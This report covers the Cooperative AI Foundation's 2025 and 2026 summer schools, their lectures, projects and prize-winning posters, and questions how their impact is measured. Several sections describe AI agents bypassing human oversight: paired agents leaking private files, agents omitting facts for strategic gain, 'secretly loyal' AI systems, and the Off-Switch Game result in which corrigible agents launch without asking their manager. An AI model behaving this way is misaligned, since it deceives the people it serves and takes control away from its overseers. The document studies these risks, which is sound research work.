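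In 2025, Tang and Agnew discussed public deliberation, with an example from Taiwan. Officials there wanted to stop fake online adverts without censorship. Participants in a representative online deliberation suggested slowing connections to the servers that hosted the adverts.

In her 2026 lecture, Tan Zhi-Xuan considered a "pluralistic" future in which many people and organisations use many different AI systems for different ends. She presented her work on agents that are cooperative by design, and on institutions that could support large-scale cooperation between AI systems and people.

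Ammann lectured in 2025 on the danger of gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose their place in decision-making at every level without any sudden leap in AI. Each step may look sensible, as when a company hands its purchasing to an AI agent because its competitors have. Better cooperation between AI agents might even speed this up by leaving people with less to do.

Schroeder de Witt lectured that year on multi-agent security, the protection of systems made up of several interacting agents. Some threats arise only from the interaction. Suppose one agent can read private files but can't send messages outside the system, and another can send those messages but can't read the files. Each may be safe alone, but if they can talk to each other, private information can get out. Testing either agent alone would miss the problem.

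## What participants produce and what is known of the results

Participants can also question the lecturers outside the talks. In 2025 every speaker held office hours, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ran as informal group conversations, and there was time for one-to-one meetings. Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so a student with a new idea may have to ask someone whether it has already failed. On its *Cooperative AI Events* page, CAIF promised office hours, career guidance and mentoring for 2026.

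Participants at Marlow introduced their research in lightning talks and at poster sessions. A speaker who can't state their research question in a few minutes probably hasn't settled on one. People are more likely to find flaws in a method at a poster session, where they can stop and argue about details.

CAIF also used Pol.is, an online tool for mapping opinion in a group. Participants proposed statements about cooperative AI and voted on them. They broadly agreed that "It's better for AI systems to be cautiously cooperative than overly trusting", which is hard to dispute because "overly" already means too much. They were divided over "AI systems will need explicit rules about when cooperation is appropriate". Such rules are easier to check but can't cover every situation. CAIF did not publish the vote counts with these examples, so the size of the split is unknown.

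### A team project and a participant's account from 2025

The team projects at Marlow ranged from gradual disempowerment to evaluating the properties of agents that matter for cooperation. Chacon-Chamorro's group proposed measuring truthfulness by the relevant information an agent omits. For example, a seller's agent could describe a used car accurately but never mention that it had been in a flood, and a test for false statements alone would miss this omission.

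Chacon-Chamorro noted the difficulty that an agent may leave something out for strategic reasons, for safety or by accident. One way to distinguish these would be to give the agent a known list of facts and vary what it stands to lose by sharing them. For example, if the agent mentions a flood when representing the buyer but omits it when representing the seller, the omission is probably strategic. Someone would still have to decide which facts are relevant.

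Chacon-Chamorro wrote warmly about the week. She was most struck by meeting people with closely related questions, and she reported coming home with new perspectives and collaborations. But she wrote this two days after the school ended, and she was already a doctoral researcher in the field. Her poster set out a four-stage research programme on how groups of AI agents cope with disruption, and an earlier paper of hers had covered the first two stages. She later published a reading list on cooperative AI, so her interest lasted, though it might have lasted without the school.

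Detailed public accounts by other participants are hard to find, especially critical ones, and people who had a disappointing week have little reason to write about it.

### How the 2026 projects worked

In Toronto, each team developed a proposal for theoretical, empirical or policy research, or for a research tool. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, one proposal was about how well language models can extrapolate a person's preferences when voting on that person's behalf, and another was about how secretly loyal AI systems might behave among other agents.

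The work began with a workshop on theory of change, led by Cecilia Tilli, who had moved from CAIF to the organisation Allelo. A theory of change is a step-by-step account of how a project would lead to some effect in the world. Writing one should reveal projects that could meet their own goals without having any such effect. For instance, a team studying AI voters would have to name who might use its findings and what they would do differently.

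Later in the week, Lewis Hammond led a session on research methods. At this stage, the team risks designing a study that can't answer the question they set out to study. Suppose they find that, 80% of the time, a model votes as its owner would have. If 80% of people vote the same way anyway, the model may only be predicting the majority view. The team needs to compare the model's accuracy with that of simply guessing the majority view.

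The teams' ideas then went through red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses. This can catch problems that a team has stopped noticing, such as owners who change their minds after seeing how the model voted. The final product was a proposal, so participants did not have to produce results in half a week, but they also did not find out whether their plan would work on real data.

Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won the Best Project Award. They proposed to study one-off bargaining between two parties with imperfect information, and asked whether changing what the parties know could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

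A simple sale shows why this might work and why it is hard. A seller who has no use for an item names a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. The item is worth either 10 or 4 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Asking 10 earns the seller 5 on average and asking 4 earns 4, so the seller asks 10, and half the time there is no sale. If the seller knew the item's value to the buyer, the seller would ask exactly that and the item would always sell. The seller would then earn 7 on average, and the buyer would gain nothing in either case.

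If the item is instead worth 10 to only one buyer in four, asking 10 would earn the seller 2.5 on average, so the seller asks 4, and a buyer who values the item at 10 gains 6. Revealing the valuation would take away that 6, whereas it does no harm in the first case. A team looking for a safe improvement would therefore have to rule out cases like the second or compensate the buyer.

CAIF praised the winners for combining ideas from across the week, including theory of change, backfire risk and a framework that ranks problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. One winner, Sauerberg, already had relevant expertise, having published on safe Pareto improvements with Caspar Oesterheld, one of the week's lecturers.

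### Molten Pot

Claude Formanek won the 2026 Best Poster Award for *Molten Pot*, a set of tests and data for offline reinforcement learning in mixed-motive settings. An offline agent learns only from records of past behaviour, which is useful where mistakes would be dangerous or expensive. But it can't experiment to find out how its partners would react to something new.

Formanek built on Melting Pot, a research tool that Duéñez-Guzmán, Matyas and colleagues (2022) developed further at DeepMind. It combines simulated environments, called substrates, with fixed groups of other agents, called background populations. One substrate with one population makes a scenario. *Molten Pot* covers five substrates and 47 scenarios, with about a terabyte of recorded behaviour, and has three kinds of test:

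1. The agent learns from one scenario, and its partners stay the same in the test.
2. The agent learns from all the scenarios of a substrate together, and must deal with different kinds of partner without being told which kind it has met.
3. The agent meets social situations that were missing from its data, such as a change of role or partners who require more cooperation before they return it.

If the recorded partners always return a favour after one kind act, an agent could learn to help once and then wait. It would give up too early with partners who need to see three kind acts first, and its data would include no such partners to learn from. Comparing the first test with the third helps to locate the fault, because an agent that does well with familiar partners has at least learned the task.

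Four representative algorithms showed clear limitations when they had to learn robust social strategies from the data alone. In *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), which announced a seminar by Formanek, the Cooperative AI Foundation called this a "social robustness gap", meaning that existing algorithms may score highly and still fail when the social situation shifts. A developer who tested such an agent only with familiar partners would therefore overestimate its robustness. The implications are less clear for LLM agents, which start with extensive written knowledge about how people behave.

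### The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game

Akash Agrawal's runner-up poster was about whether AI agents that are individually corrigible, meaning that they let people intervene or switch them off, remain corrigible in a group. Agrawal started from a model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, in which an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the agent is unsure whether the action would help, and believes the person will judge correctly, it does best to let the person decide, because the person will stop harmful actions and allow good ones.

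People make mistakes, however, and a confident agent may expect to do better without consulting them. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact limit on when an agent waits for a person, assuming the agent's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The agent waits if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the person is. This range is wider when the agent is more uncertain and narrower when the person is less reliable.

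They then considered two agents that each control an advertising campaign and share a human manager. Each agent expects that, run alone, its own campaign would earn 0.48 and the other would lose 0.48. If both run, they split one budget 40/60, and the profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. With σ² and β both set to 1, the limit is 0.5, just above 0.48, so each agent alone would ask the manager first. The table lists agent 1's expected profit, then agent 2's.

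| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both ask, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then prefers to launch too, because it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. Neither can gain by going back to asking, and both expect less than if they had both asked. Each launches because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and the manager might otherwise run only that one. The agents have the same goal, the firm's profit, and bypass the manager only because their beliefs differ.

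The margins in the table are small, but the result doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.48. Under the paper's formula, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects to gain more than 0.3 from its own campaign and to lose the same amount from the other agent's. The result does depend on the manager being rather poor, approving a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. If the manager approved such a campaign 88% of the time, the expected gain and loss would have to exceed 0.6. If the manager never made mistakes, asking would always be at least as good as launching.

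Agrawal and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears if the values of the two actions add up. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether the first agent acts or waits, so it does not affect the comparison. This condition is fragile. If running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect to add 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

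An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper gives an example in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. Each side gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2, so a system that expects the other to act will act too. Both waiting is also an equilibrium, but the paper's strict definition counts a group as incorrigible if it has even one bad equilibrium. A pair of systems that always waited in practice could therefore still count as incorrigible.

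The paper is a mathematical argument about idealised agents that have one human overseer, choose at the same time and can't communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, or give them a new way to mislead each other. Designers could try to keep the effects of agents' actions close to additive, or reward agents for waiting together.

### Prizewinners who already had ties to CAIF

These posters are good evidence of the standard of work at the school, but they don't show what the school added. Formanek had presented *Molten Pot* at CAIF's seminar on 21 May 2026, more than two months before the Toronto school. Agrawal's paper was in the proceedings of a conference held that same month, and two other programmes, MATS and the Pivotal Research Fellowship, had funded it. Sauerberg's runner-up poster presented the work on verifiable promises that Sauerberg and Oesterheld had released in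 May 2025. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys received an honourable mention for "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives", and CAIF had published a blog post with that title five days before the school began.

People who were already CAIF fellows took all three main poster prizes and made up three-quarters of the winning project team. CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) lists Formanek and Sauerberg, and its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), published that February, lists Agrawal and Apinis. Hammond, CAIF's research director, is also a co-author of Agrawal's paper. This doesn't mean the judging was unfair, since CAIF chooses its fellows for the quality of their research. Fellows in the 2026 cohort also get invitations and travel funding for relevant CAIF events, which may have brought some of them to Toronto.

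### The 74% figure

CAIF's main published measure of the school's results comes from 2024. Tilli reported that 74% of attendees said the school had increased their motivation to pursue careers in cooperative AI. CAIF did not give the number of replies or the wording of the question in Tilli's announcement or its 2024 accounts. If all 46 attendees answered, 74% is 34 people. If only 23 answered, it is 17 people, or 37% of attendees.

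Even if every participant had responded, the figure would be hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ran the survey itself, and some participants may have wanted to please hosts who also award grants and fellowships. Attendees had already made a case for their motivation when they applied. This could also make the school look less effective than it was, because people already determined to work in the field had little motivation left to gain. CAIF reported no comparison with similar people who did not attend, some of whom may have become more motivated over the same months as AI agents attracted more attention.

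Increased motivation and career progress can also occur separately. A student can leave inspired but find no supervisor or funding, and one who was already committed might gain a co-author without feeling more motivated.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) says most of its work takes years to show results. In its 2024 accounts, it wrote that in the short term it was mainly assessing how well it carried out its activities, through participant surveys and review meetings. That was reasonable when only two schools had taken place, but the first participants attended more than three years ago, and many have had time to choose a thesis topic or a job. CAIF intended its first impact report, from March 2025, to begin more systematic tracking from year to year, but its blog listed no second report up to September 2026.

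### Later careers

CAIF has not published lists of participants, so outsiders can't count how many later became its fellows, grantees or co-authors. The prizewinners who were fellows had received their fellowships before the Toronto school. Rachel Freedman became a fellow after the 2024 school, but she had attended it as a lecturer.

Applications for the fellowship rose from 177 for the first cohort (Tilli's figure was 150) to 240 for the second. This shows growing interest in the field. The school may have contributed to it, as may the online course, the recorded lectures and the fellowship money.

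Even a full list of participants' careers would need careful interpretation, because the field is small and its members already know each other. Students with such connections might well have entered the field without the school. Five of the 16 fellows in the first cohort had a supervisor who lectured at Marlow later that year: Vincent Conitzer, Eugene Vinitsky or Christian Schroeder de Witt. Vinitsky also held a grant of $150,974 from the Cooperative AI Foundation for 2024 and 2025, according to the foundation. Two lecturers were trustees of the foundation when they spoke: Gillian Hadfield in 2024 and Audrey Tang in 2025, two months after joining the board.

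A better test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, asking both groups two or three years later what they were working on. CAIF could probably do this with the applicant details it asked to keep in 2024. With around 50 participants a year, it would need to combine several editions to detect a small or moderate effect.
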